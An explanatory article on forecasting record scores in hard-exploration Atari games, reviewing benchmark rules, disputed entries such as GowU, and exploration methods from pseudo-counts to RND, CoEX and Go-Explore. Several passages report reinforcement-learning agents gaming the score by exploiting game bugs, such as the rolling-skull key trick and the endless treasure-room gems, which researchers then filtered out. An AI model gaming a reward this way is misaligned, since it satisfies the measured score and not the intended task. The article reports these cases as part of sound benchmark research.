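# Forecasting record scores on hard Atari games

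## What are the hard Atari games, and why are they hard?

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console from 1977. Since the early 2010s, researchers have used its games to test programs that learn by trial and error, and these programs soon played most of the games well. In 2015 the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent from the London AI company DeepMind, played at about the level of a professional games tester across 49 of them. A few games remained hard, especially Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. Most agents of that period scored close to zero on both, and when the best score did improve, it tended to improve by a large amount at once.

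### The software and the score

Nearly all of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), free software released in 2013 that lets a program play Atari 2600 games and receive the screen and the score. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gives three reasons for choosing these games: they vary widely, people find them challenging, and independent companies made them, so no researcher could tailor the test to a favourite method.

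The agent is the program that plays the game. It receives a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high and chooses one of 18 actions, which are the nine joystick positions with or without the button pressed. Each picture, or frame, lasts a sixtieth of a second. Agents commonly choose an action every fourth frame and repeat it in between, which makes 15 decisions per second of play. An episode is one playthrough, from the game's starting state until the player loses the last life or time runs out. The time limit is often 108,000 frames, or half an hour. The score is the total points won in an episode, and researchers usually publish the mean over many episodes.

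An agent can score well without playing well. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can repeat a loop of small rewards and ignore what a person would consider the point of the game. They also introduced sticky actions, a rule that makes the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action. The original console is fully deterministic, so without this rule an agent could just memorise a winning sequence.

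Almost all the scores come from reinforcement learning. The agent starts with no information about the game. It acts, and whenever the score changes, it receives that change as a reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, by making actions that led to reward more likely. It must also keep trying actions that its policy does not yet favor. The simplest way, called ε-greedy, is to take a random action a small fraction of the time. The agent can only learn this way if it receives rewards, because without any it has no basis for preferring one action to another.

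Raw points mean little across games, since a perfect game of Pong is worth 21 and a good game of Private Eye tens of thousands. Researchers therefore use the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Human-normalized scores set random play at 0 and a reference human at 1. In Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, which presented DQN, that human is a professional games tester. In Skiing, a downhill race, all scores are negative because they measure time. Random play scores −17,098.1 and the reference human −4,336.9. DeepMind's Agent57 scored −4,202.6 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020, *Agent57*). The agent is 12,895.5 points above random play and the human is 12,761.2 above it, so the agent's normalized score is about 1.01.

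The best possible score on Skiing is −3,272, a human-normalised score of 1.08, so an agent at human level has almost nothing left to gain. On Beam Rider, a shooting game, another DeepMind agent called MuZero reached about 275. A human-normalised score of 1 therefore doesn't show how much an agent could still improve. Badia and colleagues also concede that the reference scores may understate what people can do.

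### Sparse reward

Montezuma's Revenge is a game of ladders, ropes, traps and locked doors. To leave the first room, the player has to climb down ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and then go back to open one of two doors. The player earns no points before picking up the key. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) count about 70 decisions to reach the key, or roughly five seconds of play.

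Five seconds of play allows 18⁷⁰ sequences of 70 decisions, or about 10⁸⁸. Many of these would work, because several actions often have the same effect and a small detour does no harm. But even on the generous assumption that half of the available actions at each decision keep the player on course, a random player reaches the key with probability (1/2)⁷⁰, or about one in 10²¹. Training commonly runs for 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions, which is enough for about 714,000 attempts of that length. The chance of even one success during training is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

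The result depends heavily on the guess that half of random choices are harmless. If about 82% were, the same budget would produce one success on average. The true figure seems closer to 82% than to half. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016), an agent with no special help for exploration had entered two rooms after 50 million frames. An agent can't leave the first room without the key, so this one must have found it at least once. That was little help, since a plain DQN agent in the same paper still averaged 0.02 points after 200 million frames. An agent has to reach a reward often enough to learn from it, and one chance success among hundreds of thousands of failures is rarely enough.

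Longer sequences are far harder to complete by chance, because the probabilities multiply. In Private Eye, a detective game, Lintunen and Machado count about 600 correctly ordered decisions to reach a gun that the player needs for the case. Even if 82% of random choices were harmless, the chance of getting there would be around one in 10⁵⁰. No foreseeable amount of computing would make random play succeed at those odds, so progress on these games has had to come from agents that explore in a more directed way. A hard exploration game is one in which rewards are so rare that random play almost never finds one.

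Pitfall!, a run through a jungle full of pits and animals, has further difficulties. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) reports that its agent crossed 14 rooms before its first reward. The usual remedy, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, works less well here because many of the rooms look alike and the running clock makes every screen look slightly new. The game also takes points away for mistakes. Random play averages −229.4, so an agent that learns to avoid all risk and collects nothing improves to 0, a human-normalised score of 0.03, without getting any closer to finding rewards.

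Sparse reward also helps explain why records on these games rise in steps. Until an agent can reliably complete the next long sequence of actions, its mean score hardly moves, even if its play improves in other ways. After that, it can reach the next reward and perhaps several more. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, which has 24 rooms and four keys, the player must visit at least 15 rooms, collect at least three keys, and save two of those keys until near the end. An agent that uses its keys on the nearest doors earns points early and then gets stuck.

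### Delayed reward

Skiing is hard for a different reason. The player steers downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. Rewards are easy to find because every completed run produces one, but they come only at the finish. The agent has to work out from a single number which of its hundreds of decisions helped, a problem researchers call long-term credit assignment.

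Discounting, a standard feature of reinforcement learning, makes the problem worse. Most agents count a reward that lies t decisions ahead at γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. This keeps learning stable, and a common choice is γ = 0.99. If an agent misses a gate 500 decisions, or about 33 seconds, before the finish, the penalty at γ = 0.99 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, of its real size, so the agent has almost no incentive to pass through the gate. At γ = 0.9999, the penalty counts for 95%.

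Raising the discount factor works on Skiing. Badia and colleagues found that R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent, beat the human reference there with γ = 0.9999, but the same setting made the agent unstable across the full set of games. Agent57 avoids this by choosing a discount factor for each game. A higher discount factor requires more data, because distant rewards vary more from run to run. Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 of the 57 standard games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, the equivalent of 41 years of continuous play. Agents that cannot connect the gates to the finish may do worse than chance. Bellemare and colleagues' DQN agent scored about −26,400 on Skiing, well below random play.

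### Which games count as hard

There is no official list of hard Atari games. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) surveyed the groups of games that researchers had used and found no standard one. But two lists come up often, and a third falls between them.

The older list comes from Bellemare and colleagues, who classed a game as hard to explore if small random deviations, as in ε-greedy, are not enough to discover a high-scoring way to play. They divided the hard games into those with dense reward and those with sparse reward, and seven fell into the sparse group. The newer list is the "challenging set" of ten games that Badia and colleagues put together for Agent57 from games on which progress had been much slower than average. The reference scores below are the ones Lintunen and Machado use, except for Gravitar's rounded human score, which comes from Badia and colleagues.

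| Game | Sparse-reward list (2016) | Six hard exploration games (February 2020) | Challenging set (March 2020) | Random score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | yes | yes | yes | 0.0 | 4,753.3 |
| Pitfall! | yes | yes | yes | −229.4 | 6,463.7 |
| Private Eye | yes | yes | yes | 24.9 | 69,571.3 |
| Solaris | yes | yes | yes | 1,236.3 | 12,326.7 |
| Venture | yes | yes | yes | 0.0 | 1,187.5 |
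| Freeway | yes | no | yes | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | yes | yes | no | – | about 3,400 |
| Skiing | no | no | yes | −17,098.1 | −4,336.9 |
| Surround | no | no | yes | −10.0 | 6.5 |
| Beam Rider | no | no | yes | 363.9 | 16,926.5 |
| Pong | no | no | yes | −20.7 | 14.6 |

The lists differ mainly because they use different criteria. The 2016 list considers only exploration, and it reasonably puts Skiing among the easy games, since finding a reward in Skiing takes almost no exploration. The challenging set adds games that require long-term credit assignment, and Skiing is one of the hardest games by that standard.

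Both 2020 papers credit the 2016 paper with a list of six hard exploration games, but it lists seven. Each leaves out a different game, and neither explains why. One possible reason is that agents had already passed the human reference on both omitted games. DQN averaged 30.6 on Freeway, and the best earlier agent on Gravitar scored 15,700.

Pong seems out of place in a list of hard games, since the DQN agent in the 2016 paper already beat the human reference there. It was probably included because of Never Give Up, the agent that Agent57 was meant to improve on. Never Give Up explored well, but one version lost badly at Pong, and the full version played Surround no better than chance and scored far below R2D2 on Beam Rider. Including these games tests whether an agent built to explore can still play ordinary games. The ten games are therefore a mixed group, and a count of how often records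 fall should not treat Pong and Pitfall! as the same kind of case.

General progress on Atari is also a poor guide to progress on hard games such as Montezuma's Revenge. Aitchison and colleagues tested how well an agent's score on one game predicts its median score over all 57. Scores on Zaxxon, a space shooter, alone explained 90% of the variation in median scores. The hard exploration games were poor predictors because so many agents did no better on them than random play.

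### What it means to forecast a record

The natural quantity to forecast is the unaided record, the highest published mean score of a learned policy trained without game-specific knowledge or human demonstrations. A forecast states what that record will be on a given date, ideally as a range of values with probabilities. The time between making the forecast and that date is its horizon. A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often the event happened in comparable past periods. If a hypothetical record had risen in 5 of the last 20 quarters, the base rate would be one in four per quarter. If the quarters are independent, the chance of at least one rise is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, within a year and about 9% within a month. A forecaster should therefore expect a new record within a year but not within a month. Forecasting how far the record will rise requires a separate base rate.

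## Which scores count as a record?

Anyone forecasting the record score on a hard Atari game first has to decide which rules count. In early 2019, the published scores on Montezuma's Revenge included 8,152, 43,763, 74,500, 666,474 and 18,003,200. Any of them could have been called the record at the time, because the agents had trained and played under different rules. In August of that year, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) still described the game as unsolved by general algorithms.

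### The scores of early 2019

The lowest of these scores, 8,152, is from Random Network Distillation (RND), an agent that earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) quote this figure in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. Three of the other scores are from Go-Explore, an agent from Uber AI Labs that keeps an archive of places it has reached and returns to them to explore further. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Go-Explore* with and without domain knowledge, which is information about a particular game that designers give the agent.

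Other teams used recordings of human play. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Salimans and Chen trained an agent from one recorded game, and *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018) presented an agent guided by videos. The table also includes PPO+CoEX, which learns to identify the part of the screen it controls, and Ape-X DQfD, which imitates recorded human moves.

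| Agent | Score | Human demonstrations | Domain knowledge | Resets in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | no | no | no |
| PPO+CoEX | 11,540 | no | no | no |
| Ape-X DQfD | 29,384 | yes | no | no |
| YouTube agent | 41,098 | yes (videos) | no | no |
| Go-Explore | 43,763 | no | no | yes |
| Salimans and Chen's agent | 74,500 | yes (one game) | no | yes |
| Go-Explore with domain knowledge | 666,474 | no | yes | yes |
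| The same, best single game | 18,003,200 | no | yes | yes |

For comparison, Ecoffet and colleagues list 4,753 points for an average human, 34,900 for an expert and 1,219,200 for the human world record.

### Help with the game

Go-Explore used domain knowledge to decide whether two situations were different enough to store separately. This knowledge consisted of the character's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level, and the rooms where the character had found the keys it was carrying. Simple code could read all this from the screen. For example, it could find the character by looking for pixels with a red value of 228. Without domain knowledge, the agent compared copies of the screen shrunk to 11 by 8 gray pixels.

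On Montezuma's Revenge, giving Go-Explore domain knowledge raised the mean number of rooms it found during exploration from 35 to 238, and its final mean score about 15-fold. On Pitfall!, the agent averaged 59,494 points with domain knowledge and found no reward without it. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on the same agent, reported a score of 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge with domain knowledge.

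In both versions, the finished policy played from the screen alone, so no one could tell by watching it whether it had received help during training. The only way to find out is to read how its designers trained it.

Many researchers also give the agent milder help, either by ending a training game as soon as it loses a life, which teaches it to avoid dying, or by offering it only the joystick moves that have an effect in that game. Toromanoff and colleagues treat both as game-specific knowledge, so some researchers use "without domain knowledge" more strictly than others.

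Demonstrations help in a different way, by giving the agent a human route to follow. Salimans and Chen recorded their game with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and reached 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. They started the agent near the end of the recording and moved the starting point earlier whenever it had learned to play the rest. The agent was therefore always close to a reward that a person had already found. The YouTube agent's videos came without the joystick moves or the rewards, but they still showed it a route. The game is hard because an agent must normally find that route itself, so a series meant to track progress in exploration should leave out scores reached with demonstrations.

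### Conditions of training

A reset returns the emulator to a saved earlier state during training. An ordinary agent that dies in the tenth room has to play its way back before it can try again, whereas Go-Explore loads a saved state from that room. Exploration runs that finished the first level needed 640 million frames on average. Ecoffet and colleagues calculated that these runs would have needed 33 billion if the agent had replayed its moves from the start each time.

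Go-Explore also explored a version of the game with no randomness. Ecoffet and colleagues defend both choices by arguing that most reinforcement learning already takes place in simulators, which people can make deterministic and reset at will. If all that matters is a reliable policy at the end, they see no reason to forbid either. Toromanoff and colleagues disagree and require the same conditions in training and testing, which they consider closer to realistic tasks. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that some problems are random during training as well, and propose separate benchmarks for these and for problems that are random only in testing.

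Randomness in the test is less controversial. With sticky actions, the game repeats the previous action at each frame with a fixed probability, usually 0.25. The average delay is only a third of a frame, which hardly affects an agent that watches the screen. But if a memorised sequence contains 70 changes of action, roughly the number of decisions it takes to reach the first key, the chance that all of them take effect on time is 0.75⁷⁰, or about one in 560 million. Some delays do no harm, but over a long game the sequence will almost certainly fail.

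Machado and colleagues showed this with the Brute, a program that searches for a good sequence of moves and then repeats it. On Space Invaders the Brute averaged 1,432 points without sticky actions, about twice DQN's score. With sticky actions its average fell to 148, while DQN's score hardly changed.

An older test makes the agent wait for a random number of frames, up to 30, before it starts to play. Everything after the wait is still deterministic, so this test is much easier to pass than sticky actions. Salimans and Chen tried both tests on the same trained policy. It matched the demonstration's 71,500 points in most games after random waits, but averaged 10,000 with sticky actions.

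The amount of practice also matters. The usual budget is 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. Salimans and Chen used about 50 billion frames. Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore needed around 25 billion frames per policy, estimated from its success rate. Each final policy learned from ten successful exploration runs. Each run lasted 1.2 billion frames, and 57 of 100 succeeded. At that rate, collecting ten successes takes about 17.5 runs, or 21 billion frames. Training the final policy took another 4.35 billion on average.

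Comparison tables can hide such differences. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists average scores across the Atari games, measured against human world records, of 71.80% for Go-Explore and 71.26% for another agent, although Go-Explore used 10 billion frames and the other agent used 200 million.

Agents can also practice in many games at once, and Salimans and Chen ran 1,024. Toromanoff and colleagues compared a single copy of their agent with ten copies that pooled their experience, giving both the same number of learning steps. The ten copies scored 24,183 on Space Invaders against 7,385 for the single copy, and 274,491 on Asterix against 28,015. But the ten copies also played about six times as many frames, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of parallel play from that of more practice.

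### Mean scores and best games

Salimans and Chen's 74,500 is the score from a single game. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and they lacked the resources to repeat it to see how much the result varied. Go-Explore's 18,003,200 also comes from a single game, the best one its policies played after Ecoffet and colleagues removed the time limit. That game lasted 28.7 hours and covered 1,441 levels. The score is 27 times Go-Explore's mean score of 666,474.

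Even the mean depends on the time limit. Ecoffet and colleagues let each game run for up to 400,000 frames, or nearly two hours, while many other researchers stop after half an hour. Many of the games averaged to get 666,474 ended because time ran out while the agent was still alive, so a shorter limit would have lowered the mean.

Researchers also have to choose which policy to test. An agent's play can get worse during training, so they often save the policy at intervals and report the best one. Machado and colleagues point out that the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good a policy is, unless someone tests that policy again. Ecoffet and colleagues retested their chosen policies. Mhammedi and Cohan also retested theirs, using 500 new games. Their mean score on Montezuma's Revenge was 196,312 across ten training runs, whose individual averages ranged from 130,501 to 263,111.

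### Attempts to fix the rules

Machado and colleagues proposed a common standard in 2017. Agents should face sticky actions, training games should end only when the game is over, and researchers should tune their settings on a few games before testing on the rest. Researchers should report the average score over the last episodes of training, ideally at several points along the way, rather than the score of the best policy. An agent that plays well for a while and then collapses therefore gets a poor score. In their own tests, they averaged 100 episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

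The proposal did not set a time limit for games. Machado and colleagues stopped games after five minutes, while most later papers allowed 30. On Atlantis, a shooting game in which a good agent never dies, the longer limit alone makes the score about six times higher.

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called SABER in 2019. It keeps sticky actions and the full set of 18 actions, withholds information about lives, and ends a game after 100 hours or after five minutes without a reward. It also compares scores with human world records, which are far higher than the usual human reference.

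The rules can change an agent's score considerably. Rainbow, a strong agent from DeepMind, had a median score 4.20% of the way from random play to the world record in its original tests. When it was retrained under the 2017 recommendations, its median fell to 2.61%. That drop of 1.59 percentage points is almost as large as Rainbow's 1.8-point lead over the much older DQN when both trained under the same rules.

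The top scores on the hard games don't follow either standard. Go-Explore explored without randomness and ended training games on Montezuma's Revenge when the agent lost a life, so its score of 43,763 would not count under SABER. A series restricted to SABER results would be more consistent, but it would leave out the scores most people mean by "the record".

### The unaided record

The main series is the unaided record, which leaves out scores reached with game-specific knowledge or human demonstrations. Several other cases need a ruling.

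- **Resets and deterministic training are allowed.** A reset gives the agent no information about a particular game, and the emulator can do it for every game. The price is that the series mixes agents that had this advantage with agents that did not.
- **The test must include some randomness.** Sticky actions are the better test, but researchers only began to adopt them after 2017. Earlier scores count if the agent faced random waits or varied starting positions. If a paper reports both kinds of test, the score with sticky actions counts.
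- **There is no limit on frames or parallel games.** A limit of 200 million frames would exclude most of the top scores.
- **Only means count.** They should cover several games and, where possible, several training runs.
- **The score must belong to a policy.** Go-Explore's exploration runs found sequences worth 57,439 points on average, more than its finished policies scored. Those sequences only work in a deterministic game, so the entry is 43,763.

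Under these rules, the record in early 2019 was 43,763. They exclude Ape-X DQfD, the YouTube agent, and Salimans and Chen's agent because they used human play, and the two highest scores because they were achieved with domain knowledge.

Allowing resets affects the record more than any of the other rulings. In the comparison that Mhammedi and Cohan published in May 2026, the best score on Montezuma's Revenge without resets is about 14,517, which they read off a graph for an agent called BYOL-Hindsight. Go-Explore had already scored three times as high with resets in 2019.

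### A disputed entry

GowU, an agent from Google Research, scored the 196,312 points that Mhammedi and Cohan reported. It explores with a population of saved games, repeatedly copies the most promising ones, and then trains a policy on the best sequences it found. Mhammedi and Cohan tested it with sticky actions and say that it does not rely on domain-specific knowledge, but they gave it several rules for particular games.

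During exploration, GowU treats the loss of a life as failure and abandons that line of play. In Pitfall! it does the same whenever it loses points. Pitfall! normally ends after 20 minutes, so Mhammedi and Cohan kept the clock at 19:59 by overwriting the time in the console's memory at every step. They had to know which two bytes hold the minutes and seconds, and how the game encodes them. The clock ran normally when they trained and tested the final policy.

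The rule for Montezuma's Revenge concerns a bug that GowU found. Each level has a middle room with a torch and a rolling skull. If the character jumps left from the rope and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, the key disappears and the player receives points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it and repeat the trick indefinitely. To prevent this, Mhammedi and Cohan stored pictures of part of the middle room from several levels. Whenever GowU receives a reward, a program checks whether the current screen matches those pictures and whether there was a sudden movement near the rope. If both are true, that line of play counts as a failure.

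This can reasonably be called domain knowledge. The room number is a standard example of it, and this program recognises a particular room from pictures that people chose. Writing that program, or the code for the Pitfall! clock, required studying the game. The penalty rule also depends on the game, because treating a loss of points as failure would make no sense in Skiing, where every score is negative. All of these rules apply during exploration and determine which lines of play are kept.

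However, the rules do not show GowU where to go. The room detector cannot reward progress, because it only cancels one kind of reward, which a bug would otherwise make unlimited. Blocking that bug may even have lowered the score, since the benchmark counts points. The final policy never receives the detector's output. Treating a lost life as failure is also common practice, and DQN's training did much the same.

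Go-Explore's handling of a different bug makes it harder to justify excluding GowU. The bug that Go-Explore found lets the player stay in the treasure room at the end of a level and collect gems forever. In 51 of the 57 exploration runs that finished the first level without domain knowledge, the highest-scoring sequence exploited it. Ecoffet and colleagues removed such sequences by discarding all that had not reached the highest level found, and they count the level number as domain knowledge. They did this after exploration had finished, so it did not affect the search, but it did determine which sequences the final policy learned from. Mhammedi and Cohan dealt with the treasure room bug by discarding test games with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points.

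Whether a trick counts as a bug or as good play is partly a matter of judgment. Some of GowU's best policies wait near the first room for the key to return, which can be quicker than fetching keys from distant rooms. Mhammedi and Cohan consider this a legitimate feature of the game and note that some levels require it. But the forbidden trick in the middle room relies on the same returning key.

An experiment could show how much the special rules contributed, but Mhammedi and Cohan did not publish one. They tested GowU without its novelty measure and with different population settings, but kept the special rules in every test.

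The main series includes GowU, marked as disputed, because GowU's rules mostly prevent unwanted behavior and it would be hard to justify excluding it while keeping Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge. Without GowU, the record on that game is 43,791, the figure Mhammedi and Cohan give for Go-Explore, and GowU's score is about 4.5 times that. The objection to GowU is stronger for Pitfall!, where it averaged 101,972, because the designers changed the game it explored and gave it a rule that losing points was never acceptable.

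### Leaderboards and copied scores

For years, the easiest way to look up a record was Papers with Code, a website that ranked published results for each benchmark. Its owner, Meta, closed it in July 2025, and the AI company Hugging Face launched a page of trending papers as a successor. A ranking by score helps readers choose which papers to read, but it leaves out most of the rules described above.

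Researchers run into the same problem when they copy each other's results. The comparison tables in the papers above disagree about several agents:

| Agent | Ecoffet and colleagues | Another paper |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 11,347 | 8,152 (Mhammedi and Cohan) |
| Count-based agent of 2016 | 3,705 | 6,600 (Salimans and Chen) |
| Rainbow | 154 | 384 (*Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*) |
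| DQfD | 4,638 | 4,739.6 (Salimans and Chen) |

Differences like these can arise without copying errors, because a paper may report several scores for one agent, from different tests or lengths of training, and each table shows only one. Salimans and Chen also list 3,705.5, but they credit it to a different paper from 2017.

Some scores were wrong when first reported. Toromanoff and colleagues point to a published Atlantis score of 2,311,815 that seems impossible to reach in the 30 minutes allowed. They also found that on a few games the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million, so a nearly perfect agent can score lower than a weaker one.

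Small discrepancies between sources can change how large an improvement looks. The main series uses 8,152 for RND because Mhammedi and Cohan took their comparison scores from the original papers. PPO+CoEX, which came out shortly after RND, improved on that score by 42%, but the improvement would be less than 2% with the 11,347 that Ecoffet and colleagues list for RND. The choice of comparison matters just as much for large jumps. *First return, then explore* describes its 1,731,645 points as 150 times the previous best, which implies a previous best of about 11,540, the score of PPO+CoEX. The increase was 2.6-fold over the 666,474 that Go-Explore had already reached with domain knowledge.

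## How has the record on Montezuma's Revenge risen?

In 2013 the best published learning agent averaged about 11 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The unaided record is now 196,312, and five agents account for the entire rise.

| First published | Agent | Mean score | Jump ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 (revised June 2013) | Best learning agent in the first ALE tests | 10.7 | – |
| June 2016 | DQN with pseudo-counts | about 3,700 | about 346 |
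| October 2018 | Random Network Distillation (RND) | 8,152 | 2.2 |
| November 2018 | PPO+CoEX | 11,540 | 1.4 |
| January 2019 | Go-Explore | 43,763 | 3.8 |
| March 2026 | GowU (disputed) | 196,312 | 4.5 |

The table omits the original 2015 DQN because it scored zero on this game. GowU is marked "disputed" because it uses a few rules written for particular games.

### The first key

The 10.7 points come from the paper in which Bellemare and colleagues introduced the ALE, and were the average score of the best of five simple learning agents they tested. The first key is worth 100 points, so that agent picked it up in at most about one game in nine. The other four did no better than random play, which averaged 0.3 points. Two search methods, which plan by trying out moves in the emulator, scored zero.

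*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. At that rate, DQN would have found the key by chance a hundred or more times in its 50 million decisions, still too few to learn from.

Longer training helps up to a point. Ecoffet and colleagues found that agents without a special exploration method scored 2,500 or less, even after as many as 22 billion frames. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, averaged 2,497 in Burda and colleagues' tests. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, by Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), lists scores of 2,505 and 2,514 for two agents that did earn bonuses for exploring. The close agreement between such different agents suggests that they all got stuck at the same place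 in the game.

A record score near zero means little. In tests by Choi and colleagues, a plain agent called A2C averaged 13 points, which would have beaten the 2013 record of 10.7 even though the agent had learned almost nothing. The jump ratio of 346 is just as uninformative, because it mostly reflects how close to zero the earlier score was.

### Counting unfamiliar screens

The first agent to get much further was a version of DQN that Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues presented in June 2016. Its reward was the game's points plus a bonus for unfamiliar screens. A simple way to set such a bonus is to count the agent's visits to each situation and add 1/√n to the reward on the nth visit. This fails on Atari because hardly any screen recurs exactly, so nearly every count would be 1.

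Pseudo-counts get around this with a density model, a program that learns what the agent's screens usually look like and assigns each one a probability. When a new screen arrives, the model gives it a probability ρ. The model then learns from the screen and gives it a second, higher probability ρ′. If the model were simply counting, and had seen this screen N times among n screens, the two probabilities would be:

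ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives two screens, A and B, the same probability, 0.01. One more observation of each screen raises A's probability to 0.0198 and B's to 0.0101. The formula then gives a pseudo-count of about 1 for A and 99 for B. The larger rise indicates that A is nearly new, so its bonus is about ten times as large as B's. A screen that the agent has never seen can also have a pseudo-count well above zero if it resembles familiar ones, so the agent receives only a small bonus for trivial variations on familiar screens.

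With this bonus, the agent explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Its mean score is less certain. Burda and colleagues give 3,700 as the best earlier result and credit it to the 2016 paper. Choi and colleagues list 3,439 after 100 million frames, a figure they took from another paper or read off a plot. The 6,600 in Salimans and Chen's table is the agent's best return, not its mean.

In March 2017 another team replaced the density model with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts an image pixel by pixel. The main series omits this agent. Burda and colleagues count it among several agents that performed about as well as the original but did not beat it, and the score of 2,514 in Choi and colleagues' table belongs to this agent. However, Salimans and Chen credit a score of 3,705.5 to a 2017 paper. If that score is right and the 2016 agent did average 3,439, the series is missing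 a record that was 8% higher than the 2016 agent's score.

### Prediction error as novelty

The record then stood for 28 months, until Burda and colleagues at OpenAI published RND in October 2018. RND measures novelty without a density model. It uses two neural networks that both receive the current screen x and produce a list of numbers. The target network, f, has random settings that never change. The predictor network, f̂, learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens that the agent visits. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

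bonus(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output is meaningless but always the same for a given screen. Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen. In one game that Burda and colleagues charted, the bonus rose when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, got past a difficult obstacle or picked up an object. It rose most when the agent first reached the torch.

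Older agents earned a bonus for failing to predict the next screen. Because randomness is unpredictable, an agent could stand in front of a television showing static and collect the bonus forever, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested such a bonus while keeping the rest of their agent the same. The agent averaged 400 points, the value of the first key and one door. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether the next step would cross the boundary. RND avoids the problem because its target depends only on the screen in front of the agent.

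Burda and colleagues also improved results by letting the bonus carry over from one game to the next, so that dying in a risky jump did not cut off the novelty an agent could expect from it. Raising the discount factor for the game's points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score. In one experiment they hid the points from the agent, and with only the bonus to learn from, four of the five runs still reached a best return of 6,700.

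PPO with the RND exploration bonus averaged 8,152 points after about 2 billion frames in 128 parallel games, while PPO without the bonus reached 2,497. RND was the first agent to beat the average human score of 4,753 without demonstrations or access to the emulator's internal state.

The same paper also reports a higher average score for RND, 10,070, with 1,024 parallel games and about 16 billion frames. This figure would be the one to use under a strict reading of the rules for the unaided record, since they set no limit on frames or parallel games. The main series uses 8,152 because Burda and colleagues used it to compare RND with other agents, and later researchers have quoted it. Using 10,070 would make RND's jump ratio 2.7 and the next agent's only 1.15.

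RND often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms but rarely finished the level. It seldom saved two keys for the final doors, because the novelty bonus for distant rooms was too small to outweigh the points from opening easier doors first.

### Locating the character

A month later, Choi and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Google Brain returned to counting but changed what the agent counts. A density model assesses a screen's overall appearance, much of which is irrelevant to progress. The new method, contingency-aware exploration (CoEX), focuses on the part of the screen that the agent controls.

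CoEX trains a network to infer from two successive screens which action the agent took between them. The network divides the screen into a 9 by 9 grid and learns which squares help identify the action. Those are usually the squares that contain the character, because the joystick controls the character. The agent thus learns its own position without domain knowledge from its designers.

The agent then counts visits to each combination of position, type of room and points collected so far. The points show what the agent has already done. In the first room, an agent with 0 points still needs the key, and an agent with 100 points has the key and should look for a door. The bonus is again 1/√n.

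Choi and colleagues' agent, which learned to locate the character on the screen, scored 6,635. A version that read the character's true position from the console's memory scored 6,600, so the learned position was as useful as the real one. A similar agent that counted whole screens, grouping those that looked alike, scored 412.

These tests used A2C, but the record came from combining CoEX with PPO and training for 2 billion frames. The CoEX paper's March 2019 revision reports a score of 11,618, although Ecoffet and colleagues had earlier compared Go-Explore with 11,540. The main series uses 11,540 because Go-Explore had overtaken both figures by March. CoEX's lead over RND is less clear than the jump ratio of 1.4 implies, because Choi and colleagues took the highest average that each of three runs reached at any time in training, while RND's 8,152 is an average from the end of training.

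### Returning before exploring

In January 2019, Go-Explore nearly quadrupled the record. Ecoffet and colleagues designed it to correct two weaknesses they saw in agents driven by novelty bonuses.

One problem with novelty bonuses is detachment. A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent collects it. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one and then wanders into the eastern one. By the time it finishes there, it has forgotten how to get back to the unexplored half of the western maze. It has also used up the bonuses along that route, so no bonus leads it back.

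The other weakness is derailment. An agent has to reach a distant room before it can explore beyond it, and the random actions it keeps taking on the way can stop it from getting there. If 1% of its actions are random and every random action is fatal, it completes a route of 300 decisions only about one time in 20.

Go-Explore deals with both by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached, along with a route to each. At first the archive contains only the start of the game. The agent then repeats four steps:

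1. It picks a situation from the archive, usually with a preference for those it has rarely visited or that recently led to something new.
2. It returns there without exploring on the way, by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. It plays random moves from that point.
4. It adds any new situations to the archive, and replaces an old route if it has found a better one.

Every situation stays under consideration, which prevents detachment, and the reset prevents derailment. The agent does not learn a policy at this stage and moves randomly after each return.

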